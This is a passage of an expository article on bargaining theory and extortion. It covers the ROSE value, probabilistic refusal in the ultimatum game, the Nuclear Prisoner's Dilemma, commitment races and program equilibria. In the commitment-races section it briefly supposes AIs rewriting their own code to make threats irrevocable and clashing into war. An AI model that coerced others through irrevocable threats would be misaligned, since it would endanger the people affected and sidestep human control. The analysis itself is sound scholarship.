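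Baumann reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can read each other's source code, since better prediction on both sides doesn't obviously favour either the threatener or the target. He also suggests that an updateless Alice might decide not to use her button, a possibility that Nash's theory leaves out. Before she knew who would own the button, she was as likely to be in Bob's position as in her own. If her choice is closely enough linked to the choices of others who might extort her, a policy of extortion makes her pay as often as she collects. The payments cancel out on average, and she loses whenever somebody carries out a threat. The same reasoning leads an updateless agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, and in both cases it is weak for anyone who cares only about the position they are actually in. It also gives Alice no reason to hold back if she thinks that other people decide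 independently of her.

### A bargaining rule that doesn't reward the button

If everyone expected to settle disputes by Nash's rule, everyone would have a reason to build buttons like Alice's. Diffractor, a LessWrong contributor, makes this complaint in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022) about the CoCo (“cooperative-competitive”) value, which agrees with Nash's solution when two players can pay each other. Under that rule, someone who gains the ability to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to themselves can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor wanted a rule under which people would gain nothing by inventing such a weapon.

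The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of attractive conditions, so any alternative must break one of them. Diffractor gives up the condition that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent gets out of the way. If someone fits a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

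Diffractor's first proposal was to change the disagreement point. Each player's fallback should be their best response to what the other would do if talks failed, not a threat chosen to get a better deal. Alice would then leave the button alone, the disagreement point would be ($10,000, $10,000), and Bob would pay nothing. But many games have several such disagreement points, and there was no principled way to choose among them.

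One reader raised the more basic objection that the proposal dismisses threats based on what would be best for Alice after talks have failed. A target who follows UDT or FDT in refusing a threat rejects that way of reasoning. If Bob may stick to a policy of refusing that costs him $10,000 when it fails, it is hard to see why Alice may not stick to a policy of pressing the button that costs her $500.

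### The ROSE value

Later in 2022 Diffractor proposed a more developed rule called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Pick one player at random to go first.
2. Let the first player choose an action, on the assumption that the other will respond by simply maximising their own payoff. The first player can also pay the other just enough to respond in the way that makes their total as large as possible.
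3. Work out the most that the first player can secure in this way. It is the largest possible difference between that total and what the second player could have got by responding selfishly.
4. Choose the outcome with the largest total overall. The first player receives the amount from step 3, and the second player receives the rest.
5. Average the results over the two possible orders.

If Alice goes first and leaves the button alone, the total is $20,000 and Bob can get $10,000 without her help, so she can secure $10,000. If she presses it, the total is $9,500 and Bob can get nothing, so she can secure only $9,500. The damage to Bob lowers what she would have to pay him, but it lowers the total by the same amount. If Bob goes first, he can secure $10,000, which is the $20,000 total minus the $10,000 Alice can get by herself. Averaging over the two orders gives each of them $10,000, so Bob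 pays Alice nothing.

Diffractor also proved that any rule that meets five conditions must give this answer in games like this one, where one player acts and the other can only pay. Each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. The players never settle for an outcome when another would be better for both. Duplicate actions make no difference. The player who acts never loses by having more actions. Adding buttons that destroy either player's wealth, with no other cost to press, does not change the settlement.

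If Alice has no button, she and Bob each keep $10,000. By the last condition, this doesn't change if she gets buttons that can destroy any amount of her money and his. One of these is Baumann's button, which destroys $500 of her money and all of Bob's. Suppose she loses all the others. Losing options can't help her, so she gets at most $10,000. She can still guarantee herself $10,000 by doing nothing, so she gets exactly that, and Bob keeps the other $10,000 because the alternative would be to waste it.

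The rule also separates the two noisy neighbours without using a definition of extortion. As before, an evening of music costs Clara $30 and Rex $2, and is worth $4 to Hugo. If Clara can't threaten them in return, the two rules give these prices for a quiet evening:

| | Price under Nash's rule | Price under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo, who likes loud music | $17 | $4 |
| Rex, who plays it for the money | $14 | $0 |

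Hugo gets what the music is worth to him, and Rex gets nothing because he would rather not play it. If Alice enjoyed destroying Bob's money so much that pressing the button was worth $200 to her after its cost, Bob would likewise pay her $200.

With more than two players, the simplest extension of the rule fails. Diffractor imagines housemates living with a bomb that "wants" to explode and needs a dollar to be content not exploding. When the players split into two teams, neither team wants the bomb, because the team that includes it has to cover the dollar. The bomb's share is therefore below zero, and since it could get zero by exploding, it explodes. Averaging over every order in which the players might move avoids this and gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Diffractor hadn't proved that a solution always exists when the players can't pay each other, and some games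 have several.

### Threats that depend on the reply

Under the ROSE value, Alice gains nothing from a button that does the same damage whatever Bob does. Diffractor acknowledged that she can gain from conditional threats, which do damage only if the target makes the wrong choice. Suppose Alice can install a device that will destroy Bob's money unless he has sent her $1,000. If she goes first and installs it, his best reply is to pay, which leaves him with $9,000 of the $20,000 total and her with $11,000. If Bob goes first, he keeps his money and she gets $10,000. Her average over the two orders is $10,500, so the ROSE value has Bob pay her $500.

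If the device demanded almost everything Bob has, Alice would secure nearly $20,000 by going first, and Bob would pay nearly $5,000 under the average, slightly more than under Nash's rule. Diffractor's defence is that the payoff from a conditional threat is proportional to what the threatener gets out of it, not to the harm it would do. A device that would also burn down Bob's house would earn Alice no more than one that takes only his money. This removes the incentive to invent crueller weapons, though Alice can still gain from extortion.

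In Baumann's story, Alice threatens to press a button unless Bob pays her. Under the ROSE value, Bob pays nothing if Alice only owns the button, but he does pay if she can make pressing it depend on his reply. The baron's blackmail had the same conditional form. It is hard to design a rule that ignores such threats but still lets the grocer charge for bread.

One reader's example suggests that the rule already gives sellers too little. A baker has made a loaf and can either hand it over or bin it at no further cost, so under the ROSE value a customer who wants the loaf should pay him a cent. Nash's rule would give him half of what it is worth to her. The reader notes that they could agree a price before he bakes, but if the ingredients cost $1, that price would be only $1.01. The baker does better if the sale requires both of them to agree on a price. When a seller values something at $5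 and a buyer at $13, and both must accept the terms, Diffractor's rule sets the price halfway, at $9. So the baker's income depends on whether the model includes refusing a price among his possible moves.

A commenter later announced a different candidate that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work. Economists have also looked for ways to stop threats from setting the starting point for a bargain. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which some members of a group could break away. In their solution, members' payoffs from breaking away limit which agreements are acceptable, but aren't subtracted from everyone's payoffs as a disagreement point would be. Treated this way, Alice's button would guarantee her only $9,500, less than she already has. But their theory concerns people who leave to pursue their own interests, and Alice's button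 is useful to her only for frightening Bob.

All these rules also assume that both sides accept them. The ROSE value requires the players to know each other's payoffs and to measure them on a common scale, and Diffractor left open whether it follows from more basic assumptions about how agents reason. Another reader thought the rule had little to do with decision theory and was better understood as a norm people might adopt to avoid rewarding threats. Such a norm helps Bob only if Alice shares it. If she follows Nash's rule and demands $14,750, while he follows Diffractor's and demands $10,000, their demands add up to more than the $20,000 available, so they reach no agreement and Alice presses the button if she has bound herself to do so.

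## The ultimatum game: refusing with a probability

Yudkowsky has proposed making clashes like Alice and Bob's less destructive by refusing an unfair demand only some of the time, just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. He worked the idea out for the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics in which two strangers have $10 to divide. The proposer offers the responder part of the money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and can't negotiate.

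The textbook answer comes from backward induction. If offers are in whole dollars, a responder who hears an offer of $1 is choosing between $1 and nothing, so he accepts. The proposer foresees this, offers $1 and keeps $9. An evidential responder also accepts, because once the offer has arrived, refusing indicates only that he will miss out on $1. He has the same problem as an extortion target who pays whenever refusing would leave him worse off, because a proposer has no reason to offer more than $1 to someone known to accept it.

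An agent that follows a logical decision theory can take into account that the proposer may have predicted its answer. If she has, a policy of refusing anything under $5 gets it $5. But the same reasoning supports a greedier policy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an article on a website of technical explanations, points out that the agent would refuse anything under $9 if the proposer followed causal decision theory and knew what kind of agent she faced. She would then offer $9, since keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. The problem is harder when both players reason like the agent, because a proposer who gives in to demands for $9 will meet responders who demand $9.

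### How often to refuse

Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. If he refuses every lower offer, he and a proposer who thinks $4.99 is fair will both get nothing. If he accepts every lower offer, he will get low offers. Yudkowsky suggests accepting a low offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than if she had offered $5.

If she offers *x* dollars and he accepts with probability *p*, she expects *p*(10 − *x*). This is less than the $5 she could have had for certain when

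*p* < 5/(10 − *x*)

So he should accept $4 slightly less than five times in six, and $1 slightly less than five times in nine. The margin should grow as the offer shrinks, so that she always does worse by offering less. Arbital does this by raising 5/(10 − *x*) to the power 1.01, which gives these results:

| Offer | Chance he accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
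| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A responder who flatly refuses anything under $5 gets nothing from the last four offers. Against a proposer who foresees his policy and cares only about money, flat refusal and the probabilistic rule do equally well, because she offers $5 either way. The probabilistic rule does better only when a proposer makes a low offer anyway. Yudkowsky says in a comment included in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* (2024) that the aim is to limit the losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed.

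Other rules also discourage low offers. One LessWrong reader thought of accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so the responder would accept a $4 offer 40 percent of the time. The proposer still does best by offering $5, but the responder then turns down half of all fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without making a low offer more profitable than a fair one.

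The responder has to follow the dice roll. When it comes up "refuse" on an offer of $4, he could still take the $4, and the offer he wanted to influence has already been made. Donald is in the same position after Stormy threatens him. Someone who thinks Donald should pay will also think the responder should ignore the roll, and a proposer who expects him to ignore it will offer $1.

### Threats in the game of Chicken

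In 2024 Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong contributor, extended the rule to threats, using the game of Chicken. In his version, the threatener has committed to driving straight. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Target swerves | Target drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Threatener drives on | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each player an average of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If the target swerves with probability *p*, the committed threatener expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. So the target swerves 97 percent of the time, and the threatener averages 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given.

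The target averages −0.97 − 3 = −3.97. This is much better than the −100 from never swerving, but worse than the −1 from always swerving. He gives up 2.97 on average so that she loses 0.15 by making the threat. That makes sense only if his policy influences whether people threaten him.

If a crash costs each player 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 1,002/1,005, or about 99.7 percent. At the point where the threat just stops being profitable, the figures are:

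| Cost of a crash to each player | Target swerves | Target's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 97.14% | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 3.98 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 4.00 |

A bigger crash also hurts the threatener more, so a smaller chance of it is enough to cancel her gain. She gains nothing by escalating, and the target's average loss never rises above 4, although the rare crash is far worse.

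This depends on the crash hurting both players equally. Pressing Alice's button costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. If Bob thinks it fair that she gets nothing, and pays her $1,000 with probability *p*, she expects 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*), so he has to keep *p* below one third to make the threat unprofitable. If she has already committed to carrying it out unless he pays, he then loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $1,000 if he always paid. If the button destroyed $100,000 of his money at the same cost to her, he would lose about $67,000. The rule therefore loses little when a threat would ruin both sides, but much more when carrying it out would cost the threatener little.

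Bob also needs to know how much Alice would lose by pressing the button. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all.

### Whose idea of fairness?

The calculation for Bob assumed that Alice gets nothing in a fair settlement. If he instead accepted Nash's settlement as fair, he would owe her $4,750 and would gladly pay the $1,000. Bob therefore needs some other theory, such as the ROSE value, to decide which demands are unfair before he can use the rule to respond to them.

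The rule doesn't favour $5 in the ultimatum game either. A responder who thinks his fair share is *F* can accept a lower offer *x* with a probability just below (10 − *F*)/(10 − *x*). If he thinks he deserves $9, he accepts $5 slightly less than one time in five, and a proposer who knows this does best by offering $9. She can defend herself by using the same rule. If she thinks $5 is fair, she offers him $9 slightly less than five times in nine, and otherwise makes an offer that he will refuse. He then averages just under $5, so he gains nothing by claiming $9. Arbital compares a fair share to a Schelling point because nobody can do better by claiming more than other people think they deserve.

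Two people who honestly disagree about what is fair still lose money. Suppose the proposer thinks she deserves $6 and offers $4. The responder accepts about 83 percent of the time, so about $1.67 of the $10 is wasted on average. If she thinks she deserves $9 and offers $1, about $4.44 is wasted. The responder bears nearly all of this loss, because the rule keeps the proposer's average close to $5 whatever she offers.

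Yudkowsky had discussed such disagreements in an earlier version of the idea, which didn't use probabilities. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) describes a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If the first player accepted that division, other people would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But the first player can safely accept 10 while the second gets 11, because the second then gets less than the 12 that was on offer, and both still get more than 8.

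Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get what the *other* thinks that player deserves, which is 11 and 12 here. This wastes less, but another commenter objected that a slightly spiteful player could then name a lower figure for the other without reducing their own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's version, a player loses some payoff with each step away from fairness that they insist on.

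### Learning, haggling and pushovers

People whose offers keep getting refused might adjust their standards of fairness. In a work of fiction where Yudkowsky explains the rule, children play such games until they converge on a shared idea of fairness and refuse fewer offers. One of Samin's readers asked whether adjusting makes people exploitable again, and it can. By the figures above, a proposer loses only about a cent each time she offers $4 instead of $5. If a few rounds of this persuade the responder that $4 is fair, the proposer gets $6 in every later round.

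Samin replied that children may revise their standards as they learn how much effort a task takes other people, but that a mature agent dealing with strangers probably shouldn't. Keeping its standards fixed protects the agent, but two agents with different standards then go on wasting money for as long as they deal with each other. The reader suspected that in complicated negotiations, the waste could be almost as bad as never giving in.

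Haggling causes a similar problem. Suppose the proposer may make a second offer after a refusal. She can offer $1, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, then offer $5 if he refuses, and average about $7.22. The responder could prevent this by walking away after one refusal, but he would then lose deals in which she has a good reason to improve her offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth. Samin suggests refusing every opening offer and randomizing only on the final one, though the responder still has to work out which offer is final.

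The rule also assumes that the proposer knows she is facing someone who follows it. With Arbital's formula, she loses only three cents on average by offering $1 instead of $5, so $1 becomes the better offer for her if more than about one responder in 140 will accept anything. The others then have to refuse more often to deter her. If a tenth of responders accept anything, the rest must accept $1 less than 51 percent of the time, instead of 56 percent. Once more than five ninths accept anything, $1 is the better offer even if all the others refuse it.

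This may help explain why people are harsher than the rule requires. In one set of results, responders accepted $5 96 percent of the time, $4 79 percent of the time and $1 only 20 percent of the time. A proposer would have averaged $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1. People are also much more willing to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more. Refusing would then deter nobody, so this fits the idea that people refuse low offers to influence proposers better than the idea that they simply dislike unequal shares.

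### Does the theory lead to the rule?

A reader asked Samin whether he could state a version of logical decision theory precisely enough to derive these outcomes mathematically. Samin replied that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem at a party about a year earlier.

Shortly before the US election of November 2024, Yudkowsky answered a question from Astral Codex Ten about whether a bloc of voters should back a candidate they like less in order to punish one they like more. He compared the preferred candidate's policies to an offer in the ultimatum game, and suggested that the bloc could support her with a probability that depends on how fair the offer is. But he said that nobody had derived this solution to the game from first principles. He also thought that voting for the worse candidate looks like a threat, because the bloc would be hurting itself only to influence the better one,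 though he conceded that this concept of a threat is "not theoretically solid".

He added that CDT has a similar gap. In many games, a causal agent has reason to play its part in an equilibrium only if it assumes the other player will do the same. This reply is reasonable in general but doesn't help much in the ultimatum game, where the responder moves last. A causal responder can work out that $1 is better than nothing without assuming anything about the proposer.

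*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) puts the 2013 idea into mathematical form. It gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The fair set is an input, so the mathematics describes what players with given standards will do, but not where those standards come from. According to Arbital, nobody can yet derive a standard of fairness from scratch, and it may be impossible.

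### A player who always demands $9

LessWrong contributors sometimes imagine playing against a rock with "$9" painted on it, meaning a player who demands $9 whatever anyone else does. Like the human who wrote 9 in Slepnev's game, the rock gets $9 from anyone who makes the best reply. Samin would apply the rule to the rock too and take the $1 slightly less than five times in nine, so that the rock averages less than $5.

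But a rock doesn't respond to incentives. Refusing costs the responder about 44 cents on average, and the next player will still face a demand for $9. A farmer wouldn't turn down a field because its yield was unfairly small. Refusing is worthwhile only if the responder's policy affects how many players like the rock there are.

Samin had advised treating rocks like any other threatener. The reader who asked about a formal theory pointed out that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him should swerve. Samin agreed about natural boulders, but said the agent wouldn't swerve for one that somebody had set rolling to make it swerve, or for a player who had become like a boulder for that purpose. The agent therefore has to know the boulder's history, as Clara had to know Rex's. If it can't find out, other players have a reason to make themselves look like natural boulders, because a threatener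 gains whenever the agent mistakes her for one.

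## The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma: when both sides can commit

The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third move, "nuke", to the usual choice between cooperating and defecting. If either player nukes, both get −100. One player can commit to nuking unless the other cooperates while she defects, but he may have committed just as firmly to refusing. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, gives only the −100 payoff. The other payoffs in this table come from Armstrong's *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2010), an earlier version in which the explosion was infinitely bad. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

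| | Target cooperates | Target defects | Target nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| Threatener defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Threatener nukes | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

If neither player can commit, both will normally defect and get 1. But suppose the threatener visibly commits to defecting if the target cooperates and nuking if he does anything else. He then gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by defecting or nuking, so he cooperates. She gets 5, the highest payoff in the game.

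Armstrong, who credits the example to Yudkowsky, tells it about the baron and the countess. Once again the baron picks a tactic knowing that she will treat it as fixed. Without bombs, his best tactic is to copy her move, so both cooperate and get 3. With bombs, the same advantage lets him take 5 and leave her nothing. (Armstrong gives him nine tactics in the second game, but three possible replies to each of her three moves make 27.)

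### Doing at least as well as a rock

The 2025 post quotes an argument by Yudkowsky against giving in. If the target were replaced with a rock that had "defect" painted on it, the threatener would have no reason to nuke it, because she would only do so to influence a target who might respond. Her best move would be to defect, so the rock would get 1, while the target who gave in got 0. Since acting like a rock is easy, an agent that is doing worse than a rock should act like one.

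A rock never gets more than 1 from a sensible opponent, so Yudkowsky doesn't want the agent to be like a rock in every respect. Two players who can read each other's programs, or who have records of keeping their word, can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and get 3 each. The agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not to threats. He allows one exception, for an opponent who wants to punish particular ways of deciding and will accept a lower payoff to do so.

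The post then takes the point of view of that opponent. She nukes even rocks, which cannot respond to threats, so that nobody can escape her by becoming just as unresponsive. She accepts occasionally ruining herself to keep her other victims convinced that they should surrender. They are now playing Chicken against someone who never swerves, and the post asks whether they would really choose to be blown up.

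Calling this threatener a rock is inexact, because her move depends on the target's. If she nuked no matter what the target did, she would have no threat to make. But her policy is as fixed as the rock's, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason why the target's fixed policy should prevail over hers.

A LessWrong contributor has used Chicken to argue that no theory can always do as well as a rock that drives straight. Any sensible theory has its followers swerve for the rock. When two followers meet, they have to treat each other alike, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. With the payoffs in Samin's version of Chicken, the rock gets 5 against a follower, while another follower averages 2. The followers can prevent the rock from doing better only if they are prepared to crash into rocks, at least occasionally.

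The threatener loses heavily, though, if many targets refuse. She gets 5 from each target who gives in and −100 from each who doesn't, whereas she could get 1 from each by simply defecting. If a share *s* of targets give in, threatening is better only when 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) is more than 1. This requires *s* to be above about 96.2 percent, so threatening is worse than defecting if even one target in 25 refuses.

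The target can make a similar calculation. Suppose that a share *k* of his opponents nuke anyone who refuses, and the rest threaten only people they expect to give in and defect against everyone else. If he always gives in, he gets 0. If he always refuses, he gets −100 from the first group and 1 from the second, so refusing is better only if *k* is below about 1 percent. If the second group would cooperate with him instead of defecting, the limit is about 3 percent.

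Two different societies can therefore sustain themselves. If nearly everyone refuses, threatening others brings no benefit, so refusers are rarely threatened. If nearly everyone gives in and a few percent of players are stubborn threateners, making threats is profitable and agents do better by giving in than by refusing. An agent that knew which society it lived in could work out its best policy. Supporters of TDT hope that agents who reason well will be in the first society, but each agent has to decide before it can be sure that the others will refuse too.

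Parfit described a similar contest in *Reasons and Persons*. A man and a woman share an island. The woman always carries out her threats, and she uses a bomb that could destroy the island to make the man work for her. He frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats and letting her see that he has changed. Parfit remarks that she foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any such change. If she had, the man would have been like a rock facing someone who nukes rocks. One day she forgets that he has changed and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. He refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore that one, and Schwarz thinks the same about Donald.

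### The cookie and the letter

The threatener may herself follow TDT. Someone on LessWrong asked why a target who also follows TDT should resist her, and gave this example. Agent A has a cookie worth 1 to whoever ends up with it. Agent B has drafted a letter threatening to destroy the universe unless A hands over the cookie. If B sends the letter and A refuses, both suffer an infinite loss.

A's resolve never to hand over the cookie amounts to a threat: "don't send that letter, or we will both be destroyed". Each agent can be firm, which wins the cookie if the other gives way but destroys both if neither does. If TDT recommends that A be firm because B will then give way, then by the same reasoning it recommends that B send the letter because A will then give way. So B sends the letter, A refuses, and the universe ends. The questioner concluded that TDT can't recommend refusing all blackmail,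 though the argument doesn't show what it recommends instead.

One critic replied that the argument requires the two positions to be exactly alike, as they are for twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here they differ, because A has a cookie, B has a letter, and A keeps the cookie if neither is firm. With any difference between them, A's decision to be firm no longer guarantees that B will be. This is a fair criticism of the proof, but it doesn't help A much, because if their choices have no logical connection, A also has no reason to think that being firm will stop the letter. The critic thought TDT was undefined in such cases.

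The same person pointed out that we get a definite answer if we consider each algorithm A might use, work out B's best response to it, and choose the algorithm that leaves A best off. A then refuses, B doesn't send the letter, and A keeps the cookie. But if we start with B's algorithms and work out A's best responses, B sends the letter and gets the cookie. The player whose algorithms are considered first has the baron's superior vantage, and TDT doesn't determine which player that is.

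The two commitments have different results when everyone adopts them. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can make threats. Two players who refuse threats but accept fair offers get 3 each, while two who are bound to nuke anyone who doesn't cooperate get −100 each. This favours refusal as a rule for everybody, but it gives less guidance to a single agent whose opponents have already chosen their policies, since a lone threatener does very well among people who give in.

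### Will the other side adapt?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks supporters of these theories too often assume that the other side will adapt to them. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) considers the proposal to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. Even if everyone agreed on what is fair, the proposal would end conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or the other party chose its policy as a best response.

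The second assumption is hard to defend because it doesn't hold for the fair agent itself. The fair agent avoids choosing its policy in response to the other side's, since doing so would make it easy to exploit. A greedy agent can reason the same way and conclude that it should make its demand regardless of what the fair agent will do.

DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all come to bargain the same way. Two agents might accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent meets, so agents that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

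Yudkowsky answers that committing first gains nothing against an agent that responds sensibly. Under his rule for the ultimatum game, an unfair demand is unprofitable no matter how early the other player committed to it. A critic replied that she can use the same method on him. She could decide that his fair share is $4 instead of $5 and punish him according to how far his standard is from hers, so that he would do best to adopt hers. Yudkowsky doesn't expect intelligent agents to compete this way. But he has also said that there is a basic structural problem here that he doesn't know how to resolve, and that he was describing properties a solution should have.

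Even the procedure he proposed in 2013, in which two players with different ideas of fairness make gradual concessions until they meet, works only if both take part. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs called Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in a fight, and doesn't mind fighting much anyway. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that they won't fight and may make a bolder demand, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had stayed out. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if it had believed Clippy was staying out.

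### Commitment races

If being first is such an advantage, both sides may hurry to bind themselves before they have thought properly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's malice created their options. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and "cowards", because they adapt to threats others have already committed to. If two of them play Chicken, each will race to throw out its steering wheel first, so that the other has to swerve.

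"First" here depends on what each agent knows when it decides, not on clock time. As Kokotajlo explains, each agent learns about the others at its own pace and gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it decides. An agent that works out its opponent's strategy before settling its own therefore goes second, even if the opponent won't exist for another century. In Slepnev's number game, the human who wrote 9 beat an agent that could simulate her because the agent had worked out her choice and she hadn't worked out its. This rewards an agent for committing while it still knows very little.

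The danger is that two agents commit in ignorance of each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying heavily, but one thinks that asking for more than Nash's bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of something, and the first can use only 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of what it could use, which is 33.3 for the first and 66.7 for the second. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 66.7, their demands add up to more than 100. Each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war years after making their resolutions.

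Kokotajlo isn't certain that this will be a serious problem, and has since given some reason for optimism. Bullying is a good strategy only if most of the agents one meets are cowards, and many humans have evolved or learned to resist exploitation. But humans also can't commit themselves very firmly. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. An AI that could rewrite its own code might be able to make such a threat irrevocable.

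An agent that follows UDT can do whatever it would have been wise to commit to earlier, even if it didn't hurry to commit. DiGiovanni agrees that this could save an agent from merely careless commitments, such as ones that overlook a reasonable standard of fairness. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are playing Chicken as if neither could see the other. With Samin's payoffs, driving straight is better for an agent that is more than about 95 percent sure that the other will swerve. If both start out 96 percent sure, both drive straight and crash, even if each learns on the way that the other won't swerve, because each had decided not to use that information.

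One suggested defence against the player who throws out her steering wheel is to wear a blindfold. If she knows that the other driver can't see what she has done, she has no reason to do it. But he then decides how to drive based on his prior beliefs about her, as the updateless agents do.

Wei Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists open problems, including commitment races and how updateless agents should play games against each other, which Dai finds more confusing than anything causal agents face. Dai has also suggested that there may be no neat solution, and that intelligent agents may just race as cleverly as they can or mix racing with trade. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* takes a similar view of the theory's limits. Choosing a policy in advance makes clear sense for one agent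 in a game whose rules and probabilities are known, but with a second agent, the best policy depends on a policy the other is choosing at the same time.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other's code have more options than agents that must guess each other's moves. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

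*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) quotes a short program by R. Preston McAfee for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits "always defect" instead, the programs no longer match, so the other one defects too. The player who switched then gets 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

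This doesn't require TDT. DiGiovanni points out that a causal agent can also submit McAfee's program, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. But the program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. More flexible programs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

Reading code doesn't protect anyone from nuclear blackmail. Consider this pair of programs:

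- Target: always cooperate.
- Threatener: if the other program is "always cooperate", defect; otherwise nuke.

The threatener gets 5 and the target gets 0. If the target submits any other program, he gets −100, and the threatener can't do better because 5 is the highest payoff in the game. So this pair is an equilibrium, just as two copies of McAfee's program are. Any outcome in the table can be an equilibrium if each program plays its move in that outcome against the expected opponent and nukes any other program.

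Transparency does not remove the bad equilibria of the original game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a simple proof of this for games where players may submit programs that ignore their input. If two fixed moves are in equilibrium in the original game, the programs that always play those moves are in equilibrium in the open-source game. Two players can therefore still be stuck with "always defect", or even "always nuke", because neither gains by being the only one to change.

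DiGiovanni and colleagues show how transparent programs can clash without anyone being irrational. Two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to software. They meet only if both programs pick the same slot. The first person's payoff comes first:

| Both pick | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1, 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| Different slots | 0, 0 |

Each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that chooses its owner's favourite slot, but switches if the opponent's code always chooses a different one. The best response to such a program is to always choose your own favourite, so the first person submits "always Slot 1" and the second submits "always Slot 2". Each program can read the other's code, but neither uses it, and the meeting never happens.

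### Renegotiating a clash

The remedy that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose leaves each person's original program in place as a default and adds a step for renegotiation:

1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate. If it can't, play the default.
2. Work out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, play the improvement. Otherwise, play the default.

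In the meeting example, both programs could propose Slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, so the inflexible pair would get 1 each instead of nothing. Neither person gives up their original demand, which still wins against a default that yields.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off whatever strategies they started with. The agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players will be willing to renegotiate far enough for each to get at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the meeting example, that is 1 each. They also show that, in general, no higher payoff can be guaranteed.

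In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding figure is 0, because the efficient outcomes include those in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A threatener and a refuser who would otherwise have blown each other up would each get at least 0 instead of −100, though this could be less than the 1 each would get if both defected.

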